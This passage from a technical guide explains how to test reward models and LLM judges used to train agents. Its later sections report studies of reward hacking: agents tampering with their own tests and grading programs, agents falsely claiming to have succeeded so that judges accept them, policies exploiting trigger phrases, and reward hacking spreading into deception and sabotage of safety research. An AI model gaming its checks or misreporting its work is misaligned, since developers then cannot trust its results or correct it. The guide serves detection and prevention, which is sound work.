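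Choudhury tested a related method when only 10,000 attempts were available for training the reward model. Each step's label was an equal mix of the usual value and the progress the step would bring an existing policy with a 65% success rate. The agent's success rate rose steadily to 82% with the mixed labels, whereas with the usual labels it dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. This stability depended on a large amount of earlier data, because the progress estimates came from 70,000 attempts by the existing policy. The mixture also changes which action gets the highest score at a given point, so Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee doesn't cover it.

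## Testing a reward model before relying on it

Before using a reward model, a developer needs to know whether its scores are good enough for the job. No single test can show this, because different uses depend on different properties of a score. The five tests below apply to both reward models and LLM judges, called "scorers" here. The tests require more resources as they get closer to real use.

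| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out attempts | How often the scorer accepts right attempts and rejects wrong ones | How reliable its acceptances are when success is rare |
| Ranking | How often a right attempt outscores a wrong one | Whether it can rank attempts at the same task |
| Calibration | Whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right | Whether the scores separate good attempts from bad |
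| Best of N | The success rate of the attempts it picks | Mistakes below the top of the ranking |
| Short training run | Whether the policy really improves | Failures that appear later in training |

### Accuracy and the base-rate problem

The developer tests the reward model on held-out attempts, which are labelled attempts kept out of its training data. These should come from tasks that aren't in the training data, since the model may otherwise rely on having memorised what a task's right answers look like. The developer chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, counts every attempt that scores above it as accepted, and compares these decisions with the labels.

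Park and colleagues' verifier was right about 91% of the time on school maths. Suppose that a scorer accepts 91% of right attempts and rejects 91% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would accept the following:

| Attempts that succeed | Right attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 455 | 45 | 91% |
| 100 | 91 | 81 | 53% |
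| 10 | 9 | 89 | 9% |

The last column is the scorer's precision. If $\pi$ is the policy's success rate, and $p$ and $n$ are the false-positive and false-negative rates, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-n)\,\pi}{(1-n)\,\pi + p\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The scorer is equally good in all three rows ($J = 0.82$), but precision falls because there are more wrong attempts to accept by mistake. If a developer used this scorer to filter training data for a hard task, where one attempt in ten succeeds, they would train on almost as many failures as successes. To restore 91% precision, the scorer would have to accept only 1% of wrong attempts instead of 9%.

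Overall accuracy can hide a reward model's errors. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a model that rejects every attempt is 90% accurate. A useful report therefore gives the rate at which the model accepts failed attempts, the rate at which it rejects successful ones, and the share of test attempts that succeeded.

### Ranking

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures ranking without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two right attempts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three wrong ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the right attempt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5. Changing the share of right attempts doesn't change the AUC, as long as the attempts are of the same kind.

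A reward model can get a high AUC just by separating easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of two tasks, and gets nine right on the easy task and one right on the hard one. A scorer that gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard one, regardless of what the agent did, has an AUC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 90%. But because it gives all attempts at the same task the same score, it can't rank them, and every advantage in GRPO would be zero. A developer can catch this by calculating the AUC separately for each task and averaging the results.

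A gap of this kind may have appeared in tests of coding agents. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) evaluated reward models on 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and calculated the AUC over all 16,000 attempts together. On attempts by the model Qwen3-Coder-Flash, their own reward model, also called SWE-RM, had an AUC of 0.783, and an older scorer from the SWE-Gym project had 0.776. When each scorer picked the best of 32 attempts, SWE-RM's picks solved 62.0% of the tasks and the older scorer's solved 51.2%, no better than a single attempt (51.6%). The older scorer may have learned mainly which tasks were easy. It may also have been unable to read many of the attempts, since earlier scorers of this type usually had a limit of 32,000 tokens.

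### Calibration

To test calibration, the developer sorts attempts into groups by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its attempts that are right. If only 60% of the attempts with scores near 0.9 are right, that group is off by 0.3. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{m_b}{m}\,\big|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\big|$$

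Here $m_b$ is the number of attempts in group $b$, and $m$ is the total. A low ECE is necessary for a filter with a fixed threshold, but it is weak evidence that a score is informative. For example, the scorer that gave 0.9 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard one has an ECE of zero.

Shum and colleagues trained versions of their reward model on the same amount of data but with different proportions of right and wrong attempts, then tested them on attempts by a stronger agent, Qwen3-Coder-Max. Calibration varied widely across the versions, while other measures barely changed.

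| Right to wrong attempts in training | AUC | ECE | Tasks solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The ratio of right to wrong attempts in the training data probably explains much of the calibration error. A model trained on one right attempt for every eight wrong ones learns that about 11% of attempts are right, but Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds 67% of the time. The difference of 0.56 is close to the measured error of 0.541, although the match is looser at a ratio of 1:4. Correcting the odds for the policy's success rate, as described for balanced training data, might therefore remove much of the error without retraining.

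Calibration also depends on the amount of training data. A version trained on 500 attempts had an ECE of 0.481, seven times that of a version trained on 100,000.

### Picking the best of N

In this test, the agent makes N attempts at each task, the scorer picks one, and a trusted check determines whether that attempt is right. The result means little without two reference points: the success rate of a random choice, and the share of tasks for which at least one of the N attempts is right, which is the most any scorer could achieve.

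Wang and colleagues, who built Plan-RewardBench, ran this test on BFCL v4, a tool-calling benchmark, choosing one of four attempts per task. Random choice scored 49.32, and a perfect scorer would have reached 61.47. The LLM judge Qwen-Plus reached 55.14, which is $5.82/12.15$, or 48%, of the possible gain over random choice.

The developer should repeat the test for several values of N. Some reward models that Shum and colleagues trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts picked worse attempts as N grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally picked better ones. As in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, a larger pool was more likely to contain an attempt that the scorer overrated. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the highest accuracy this method can reach depends on the scorer's performance at its strictest thresholds, which tests with small N can't predict.

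Best-of-N tests also barely measure how a scorer ranks the attempts below the top one. A scorer can pick the best attempt and still score a complete failure above a near miss, which would give GRPO a wrong training signal.

### A short training run

The most direct test is to train a policy on the reward model's scores for a while and have a trusted grader mark fresh attempts from each checkpoint. The grader could be a person, a more thorough set of tests, or a stronger judge that isn't used in the training. If the reward rises and the trusted marks don't, the reward model is rewarding something other than success.

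Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing a training run that uses the reward model with runs that use random rewards or reward only the answer's format, since training can improve a policy even when the reward is uninformative. They also recommend repeating runs with different random seeds. These extra runs are slow for agents, whose attempts may take hours.

A short run can't rule out a later failure. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge seemed to work until about step 450, so a 200-step trial would not have revealed the problem.

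### Benchmarks for agent attempts

Developers can also compare scorers on public benchmarks, although these use other agents' attempts. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on whole attempts at web tasks. The similarly named *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests them on single steps, using both text and images. Plan-RewardBench tests whether scorers can pick the better of two whole attempts.

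| Benchmark | What the scorer judges | Size | Best overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | Whether a web attempt succeeded | 1,302 attempts | 69.8% precision |
| Agent-RewardBench | Which of two responses at one step is better | 1,136 pairs | 61.6% accuracy |
| Plan-RewardBench | Which of two whole attempts is better | 1,171 pairs | 69.96% accuracy |

Random guessing would score 50% on the last two measures. Its score on the first, precision, would depend on how many attempts succeed.

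For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues ran agents based on four language models on 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks. The tasks included shopping, posting on a forum and updating an IT system. Six experts labelled each attempt for success, unintended side effects and pointless repetition. On a set of attempts labelled by two experts, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 LLM judges tested reached 70% precision, the share of attempts marked successful that the experts also labelled successful. The best judge, GPT-4o, found 83.1% of the successful attempts. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% but found only 55.9% of the successes. For example, one check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence naming the park. The judges date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

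In these results, the base-rate problem also makes the GPT-4o judge look less strict on the tasks where it was stricter. The published success rates imply that it accepted about 24% of failed attempts on WebArena, a set of everyday web tasks, and only about 6% on WorkArena++, a set of harder office tasks. Its precision was still lower on WorkArena++ (63.0%, compared with 70.2% on WebArena) because the agents succeeded there only 15% of the time, compared with 38% on WebArena.

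Men and colleagues collected responses from ten models in seven settings, including phones, websites, autonomous driving, Minecraft and travel planning. They paired right responses with wrong ones, used three small models to remove pairs that were too easy, and had three graduate students remove mislabelled pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest at 61.6%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 61.4%. These models are from 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.3% on perception and 71.2% on planning but 22.4% on safety. Guessing would score about 50%, so Claude usually preferred the wrong response on safety.

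Plan-RewardBench covers four situations: refusing unsafe requests, responding when no tool is suitable, planning, and recovering from errors. About 70% of its attempts are ordinary agent runs. The rest contain deliberate faults, some of which Wang and colleagues made by changing a few words in a good attempt while leaving the tool calls intact. A panel of LLM judges rated the attempts from 1 to 5, and a separate pass confirmed which attempt in each pair was better. Two people then checked 291 pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86 across the situations.

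Qwen-Plus scored highest, but Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a purpose-built reward model, was close behind at 69.21%. GPT-5 was best on safety (84.8%) and Gemini 3 Flash was best when no tool was suitable (75.6%). The labelling panel included newer GPT and Gemini models, which may have favoured judges from the same families. The safety results come from only 51 pairs, so a score of 55% could be about 14 points too high or too low.

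### Where scorers go wrong

On Plan-RewardBench, LLM judges lost the most accuracy as the number of tokens grew. Several evaluators did worse than chance above 32,000 tokens, perhaps because the judges had to read both attempts in a pair at once. However, few pairs can be that long, since the longest single attempt has 29,622 tokens.

On the same benchmark, LLM judges were right 65.8% of the time for attempts with more than 30 turns, while purpose-built reward models were right only 52.0% of the time. Average accuracy was low for both short and long attempts, at 58.5% for up to five turns and 57.5% for more than 30, compared with 68.3% for 16 to 20. Many of the short attempts test whether the agent should use a tool at all, so the type of task may explain part of this pattern.

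An attempt may also be too long for the reward model to process. Shum and colleagues found that with a limit of 32,000 tokens, their reward model could score only 12.5% of coding attempts, and its picks from 32 attempts per task solved 67.4% of the tasks. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score every attempt, and its picks solved 74.4%. A test that excludes overlong attempts without reporting them would not reveal this problem.

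Judges also commonly make the mistake of believing the agent. In one of the web attempts that Lù and colleagues examined, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed in its reasoning that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge reported a purchase. Attempt D's false report in the booking example could deceive a judge in the same way. Giving a judge more evidence didn't always help. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page and 62.1% when it also had a text description of the page.

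Wang and colleagues report that judges rewarded unnecessary tool calls, counted blindly repeating a failed call as a recovery, and preferred agents that completed the original plan after the user had changed the request. Judges also often overlooked an unsafe step that came at the end of many helpful turns. Training a policy on such scores would encourage it to make extra tool calls.

### Does a better test score mean a better policy?

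In the one comparison available, benchmark accuracy was a good guide to how well a scorer picked the best attempt. The five scorers that Wang and colleagues tested on BFCL captured 48%, 40%, 25%, 23% and 1% of the possible gain. Their accuracies on Plan-RewardBench were 69.96%, 68.92%, 66.45%, 66.46% and 50.67% respectively, which puts them in almost the same order.

Training is less predictable. Gupta and Joshi describe three relevant findings:

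- xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify at checking maths answers, but as a reward it improved the policy's score by only 0.8 points.
- In a study of judges, those with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it.
- A judge that graded answers against a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, RewardBench, but it trained better policies.

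The small gain from xVerify fits the formula for random errors, in which a higher $J$ mainly speeds up learning. The harm done by the weaker judges is harder to explain. On a balanced test, 81% accuracy corresponds to a $J$ of 0.62, which should slow learning without reversing it, so their errors were probably not random. The results also don't cover accuracies between 81% and 92%, and nothing suggests that the same limits would apply to another task.

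The checklist judge's success may have to do with whose answers the benchmark contains. RewardBench measures accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but during training a reward model scores only the policy's own. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy on one set of answers can rise while accuracy on the other falls. They trained five reward models for chat, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, in place of the true reward. They also made a version of the true reward that ranked every answer correctly but gave the answers much closer scores.

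| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Half and half | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, little separation | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Reward variance is the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward for that prompt, after putting all the reward models on the same overall scale. Policy updates depend on these differences, so if all the answers the policy is likely to give have almost the same score, the updates are tiny even when the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\text{variance}^{-1/3}$, so an eightfold drop in variance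 doubles this minimum.

In experiments with the language model Pythia-2.8B, training with a perfectly accurate reward model that gave different answers similar scores improved the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general rule.

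For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse, so a short training run can favour the wrong reward model.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. In a second experiment with public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. The least accurate reward model produced the highest variance and the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in the true reward. GRPO divides by the spread of each group's rewards, which should weaken the effect of low variance, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO.

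For coding agents, the best evidence comes from Shum and colleagues' comparison of two early reward models. Using model A to pick the best attempt raised the success rate by 4.7 points, and using model B raised it by 4.5, so they looked equally good. But a policy trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's.

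The SWE-RM paper then compares agents trained with four kinds of reward. One of these, the combined reward, added SWE-RM's score to 1 if the agent's code passed the tests, to 0 if it failed, and to −0.5 if the agent didn't finish. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on benchmarks other than SWE-bench Verified.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
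|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward led to a score of 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the tests alone. The poorly calibrated model did far worse than the others, even though it was about as good at picking the best attempt.

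Shum and colleagues blame both weak ranking and poor calibration. The experiment can't separate their effects because the bad model had both faults, but weak ranking seems the more likely cause. A reward model that scores every attempt 0.3 too high is poorly calibrated, but this doesn't affect training that compares attempts within a group. Calibration errors do damage when they differ between attempts at the same task, and such errors also disturb the ranking. In the examples that Shum and colleagues plotted, B's scores for right and wrong attempts overlapped heavily.

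### What to report, and when to test again

The following list combines the tests above with the protocol that Gupta and Joshi recommend:

1. **The scorer:** its version, prompt, threshold and input limit, and the share of attempts it couldn't read or score.
2. **The test attempts:** which policy made them, how many tasks they cover, how many succeeded, who labelled them, and how often the labellers agreed.
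3. **Errors:** the false-positive and false-negative rates with their margins of error, and the precision at the success rate expected in use.
4. **Scores:** the AUC within tasks and across them, the calibration error, and the spread of scores among attempts at the same task.
5. **Selection:** the best-of-N results for several values of N, next to random choice and the highest possible result.
6. **Training:** the trusted grader's marks alongside the reward, for several runs and for the comparison runs with uninformative rewards.
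7. **Weak points:** separate results for long attempts, unsafe actions, and attempts in which the agent makes false claims.

These results describe the scorer's performance on one policy's attempts, and training changes the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, whose mistakes were presumably more convincing. That comparison was across different models, not across one model's training, so the size of the effect in training is uncertain.

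The developer should therefore label a fresh sample from the newest policy at regular intervals and recalculate both error rates. A developer who tracks only precision could miss the judge's decline. Suppose the policy's success rate rises from 10% to 50%, while the judge's rejection rate for wrong answers falls from 68% to 17% and its acceptance rate for right answers stays at 90%. The judge's precision would rise from 24% to 52%, even though its $J$ would fall from 0.58 to 0.07.

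## What happens when an agent is trained to raise the score

A checker or reward model can pass every test before training and still fail during it, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly. If a certain kind of wrong attempt gets a 1, training makes it more common, so the scorer makes the same mistake more often.

### Why training finds errors that a test set misses

Suppose that a judge for the booking task never rejects a right attempt, and accepts a wrong one only if it ends with the words "your new flight is confirmed". If one wrong attempt in 1,000 ends this way, the false-positive rate $p$ is 0.001 and $J$ is 0.999. A developer who reviews 200 wrong attempts has an 82% chance of never seeing the phrase.

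Training produces far more attempts than an audit can cover. Among 100,000 wrong attempts, the phrase would appear about 100 times even if the policy stayed the same. But each of those attempts scores 1, so GRPO gives it the same advantage as a real success in its group. This makes the policy more likely to produce the phrase in the next batch, and the cycle can continue until every failed attempt ends with a false confirmation, like attempt D. By then $p$ is close to 1, even though the judge hasn't changed.

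The policy can learn to exploit this error because its own words trigger it. Random errors mostly slow learning, because no feature of an attempt predicts them and training has nothing to reinforce. Wrong reference answers aren't random, but they are part of the task, so the policy can't create more of them. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

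Park and colleagues trained the scorer and the policy on different problems. This doesn't prevent the policy from learning phrases that earn undeserved high scores, because a phrase that works on one problem may well work on the rest.

### A controlled experiment with faulty checkers

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark these answers perfectly, so they could plant errors in the checker and still track the models' true accuracy. Each training step used four attempts at each of 64 problems, and the main runs lasted 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of right answers to 500 new problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

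| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
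| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A checker that accepts half of all wrong answers has a $J$ of 0.5, yet Qwen lost only 3.4 points when trained with it. The "python" checker made very few errors at the start, but training with it destroyed both models' ability to do the task. Rejecting a particular format did little harm, because the policy could stop using that format and keep learning. When a checker rejected every right answer written in English, Qwen recovered by answering in Chinese.

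With the 10% tolerance, accuracy rose for a while and then levelled off. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all attempts at a problem then received the same reward, which left the policy little to learn from.

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A policy that learned to generate "Certainly" usually went on to solve the problem, but one that learned to generate "python" wrote a program it had no way to run, then made up its output. For the sum above, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

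Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the trigger's conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that attempt $y$ would get from a perfect checker. A positive value means that attempts with the trigger tend to be better than average. The researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases, trained one model with each phrase as the trigger, and compared the results with the phrase's conditional advantage and frequency before training. These are four of the phrases:

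| Phrase the checker accepts | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but one was harmless, while the other eventually led the policy to repeat its instructions instead of answering. The rarer phrase died out because right answers earned the same reward and were better established. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when fairly rare, because they tended to occur in right answers, and accuracy then levelled off.

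Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues treat the two as separate factors, and the results for the four phrases support this, because the product doesn't rank the outcomes correctly. In table order, the products are 0.033, 0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, but the third phrase had the best result and the fourth had the worst.

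An error is also harmless if the policy never finds it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", and it learned as well with that checker as with a perfect one. When the checker accepted wrong "python" answers only half of the time, the two original models didn't exploit the error either. This is probably because a right answer always earns a 1, so once a policy solves more than half of the problems, an attempt that earns a 1 only half of the time scores below the average.

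Making a checker stricter can lead to worse policies. Egashira and colleagues halved a checker's tolerance by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. The stricter checker made fewer errors at the start, but training with it produced worse policies, especially with OLMo. This is probably because it pushed the policies towards consistently high or consistently low answers.

One remedy was to replace the faulty checker with the perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this every tenth step was enough to turn most of the plateaus into slower learning. With "python", accuracy still collapsed at that rate, and only a perfect check every second step prevented it. Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers. The faulty checker therefore accepted everything, and all the useful learning came from the steps graded by the perfect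 checker. An agent's attempt may take a person hours to grade, so getting reliable grades on half of all training steps would rarely be practical.

These results all come from one arithmetic task with planted errors. The overall pattern held across repeated runs, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter model. But a real judge may have many unknown triggers, and a developer can't calculate the conditional advantage of those.

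### Learned scores under training

Real scorers can have triggers too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case from OpenAI. The company had built a reward model to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, and the model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Policies trained on it learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained further models on some of these policies' outputs, which spread the habit.

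Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Agrawal in which a process reward model, meant for scoring individual steps, was used to reward whole solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16% while its reward rose. The fix was to use the step scores only for groups in which every attempt had failed the correctness check, since the check alone gives those groups no signal. In every other group, the policy was rewarded only for right answers.

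In another experiment, by Tiwari, rephrasing a policy's answers removed 43% of the policy's gain in reward. If the average reward had risen from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, rephrasing would have lowered it to about 0.61. Much of what the policy had learned was a way of writing that the scorer rewarded. One of the process reward models in this research had resisted a deliberate attack before training, but a policy still learned to exploit it.

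LLM judges have failed more completely. Zhao trained a policy with a judge that tended to accept the opening words of a reasoned answer, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became just the heading "Thought Process:". Li trained ten policies on maths problems with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Five collapsed, most of them into giving empty answers, and those habits were established within about 170 training steps. The other five did not collapse, even though they used the same judge and the same kind of problem, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

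Li also trained the judge to reject the contentless outputs that had fooled it. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The hardened judge also prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But when Li searched for new triggers, the hardened judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the wrong answers that contained them. Zhao reduced the acceptance of known triggers to 0.1% by training a judge on unfinished answers labelled as wrong, but tested that judge only on fixed outputs, not as a reward.

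Rubrics don't remove the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that planted eight biases in rubric judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, so a 200-step trial could have missed some. Policies took longer to find the biases that had less to do with the task.

In a study of medical answers, Mahmoud looked at the criteria that a weak judge began to credit during training. The share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge didn't get worse in this way, but the rubric itself was then the problem. When judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

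### Can a policy game a pass/fail check?

Some researchers think program-based checks avoid reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey which argues that verifiable rewards practically eliminate it, because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. Another paper calls exact matching against a reference answer "unhackable".

A confident tone has no effect on a program that compares numbers. The rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues audited mostly erred by rejecting right answers, and Egashira and colleagues found that such errors usually only delay learning. The policy in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did not learn to exploit its weak tests over 800 steps.

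Still, a check can be accurate but test the wrong thing. Helff trained models on puzzles that required working out a general rule from examples. The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right label for each example, and on up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one trained model listed the labels instead of giving a general rule. From about step 250, the reward no longer matched true success. With a stricter checker that rejected such lists, the reward continued to match true success. Formal proof checking has the same weakness, because a proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and the person who wrote the statement may have made a mistake. An audit of five proof benchmarks reported 4,833 possible faults, 398 of them confirmed by machine.

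Agents can also tamper with the check itself, because they can act on the computer that holds it. Khalifa gave models a task in which they could alter their own tests. When trained by reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to do so, and their true performance stopped improving. Khalifa then had six models imitate another model's attempts, 1.2% of which contained tampering, before the same training. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began tampering within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Tampering peaked at 80–90% of attempts. Removing the attempts that had earned their reward by cheating from the imitation data kept models from learning to tamper from it.

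An agent that isn't tampering with its grader early in training may still do so later. In coding experiments by Wu, models tried to alter the program that graded them, failed, gave up for a time, and later succeeded. This happened most readily when the models earned little reward from honest solutions. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, ended up tampering in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Wu found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied tampering, and reduced the advantage of attempts that showed it. Tampering fell to 24.9% and the success rate rose to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern only while the model generated answers left tampering at 72.3%.

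Repairing the environment deals with the cause more directly, by removing the agent's access to the check or strengthening weak tests. Gupta and Joshi report three results:

- In a benchmark of tool-using agents, hardening the graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, and agents completed as many tasks as before.
- An automated repair process fixed nine of eleven coding tasks that wrong patches could pass, for a total of $3.60.
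- Repairing the 18 worst test suites in a set of Python problems removed about half of the undeserved rewards.

Most of these repairs haven't yet been tested under reinforcement learning, and stronger agents may look for ways around them. Rogero describes agents that searched for leaked answers elsewhere when one source was closed. In a review of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8, an auditing model judged that 63% of the successful fixes came from finding a known solution. The tests correctly passed those fixes, but rewarding them in training would have taught the agent to search for answers.

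So the claim holds best for a policy that returns a single answer and can't access the reference or the checker. It doesn't hold if the agent can access its own tests, or if the check covers only part of what the developer wants.

### From one exploit to a general habit

An agent that learns one reward hack may also learn to focus more on whatever is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as pleasing the grader even when the model knows that its developers want something else. This tendency increased during one company's full-scale training run and was much stronger in models deliberately trained to reward hack. The paper hypothesizes that safety training could teach such a model to satisfy the grader without changing its values.

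Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the task. In a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, models learned to exploit flawed coding environments and then misbehaved in other settings. According to Rogero, the misbehaviour included deception and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback removed it from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, follows up this study.

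A more successful remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the environment was acceptable. A model that exploits it is then not learning to disobey, and the bad behaviour spreads less. Later work found gaps in this method, and Anthropic recommends it only as one defence among several. Asking a model not to cheat is less effective. In a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the model cheated in 80% of attempts both with the original prompt and when asked not to cheat, and in 95% when asked to use only the methods the task's designer had intended.

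Developers may not notice the problem before release. In its alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a security exercise that can't be solved within the rules. It has also renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour.

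Current models differ widely in how often they exploit a flawed task. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of this behaviour. The company reported that the lowest rates, 0.7% to 9.5%, all came from OpenAI and Anthropic models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, citing TechCrunch, gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

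These figures cover only 25 scenarios. A rate of 0.8% must come from many runs of each scenario, since a single failure in 25 would be 4%. Repeated runs give little evidence about unfamiliar scenarios. The rates also don't show which training methods made the difference. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also does private testing for AI companies.

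### Signs to watch during training

The clearest warning is a rising reward beside a flat or falling trusted grade, so the trusted grading used in a short trial run should continue throughout training. The two numbers also give an estimate of the false-positive rate. If $R$ is the average reward, $s$ is the share of attempts that are really right, and $n$ is the false-negative rate, then

$$p = \frac{R - s(1-n)}{1-s}.$$

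Suppose that $n$ is 0.1 and that half of the attempts are right throughout. If the reward rises from 0.55 to 0.90, $p$ has risen from 0.2 to 0.9, and the agent hasn't improved at all. Small gaps between the reward and the trusted grade are harder to interpret because, with 200 graded attempts, chance alone can move the trusted grade by about 7 percentage points in either direction. A developer should therefore look for a gap that persists over several samples.

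The trusted grader can also fail, particularly if it is another language model. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained on judges that reason before they answer. These policies also learned to fool the stronger judge used as the reference, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. People therefore need to read some of the attempts, especially the highest-scoring ones.

Other signs are easier to monitor. Attempts at a task may suddenly become much shorter or start to share the same opening. Rewards within a group may become nearly identical even though the tasks are still hard, as happened with Egashira and colleagues' tolerant checker. Scores may drop when a developer rephrases the answers. For agents, the most direct sign is any attempt to change the tests or the grading program, and failed attempts deserve as much attention as successful ones.

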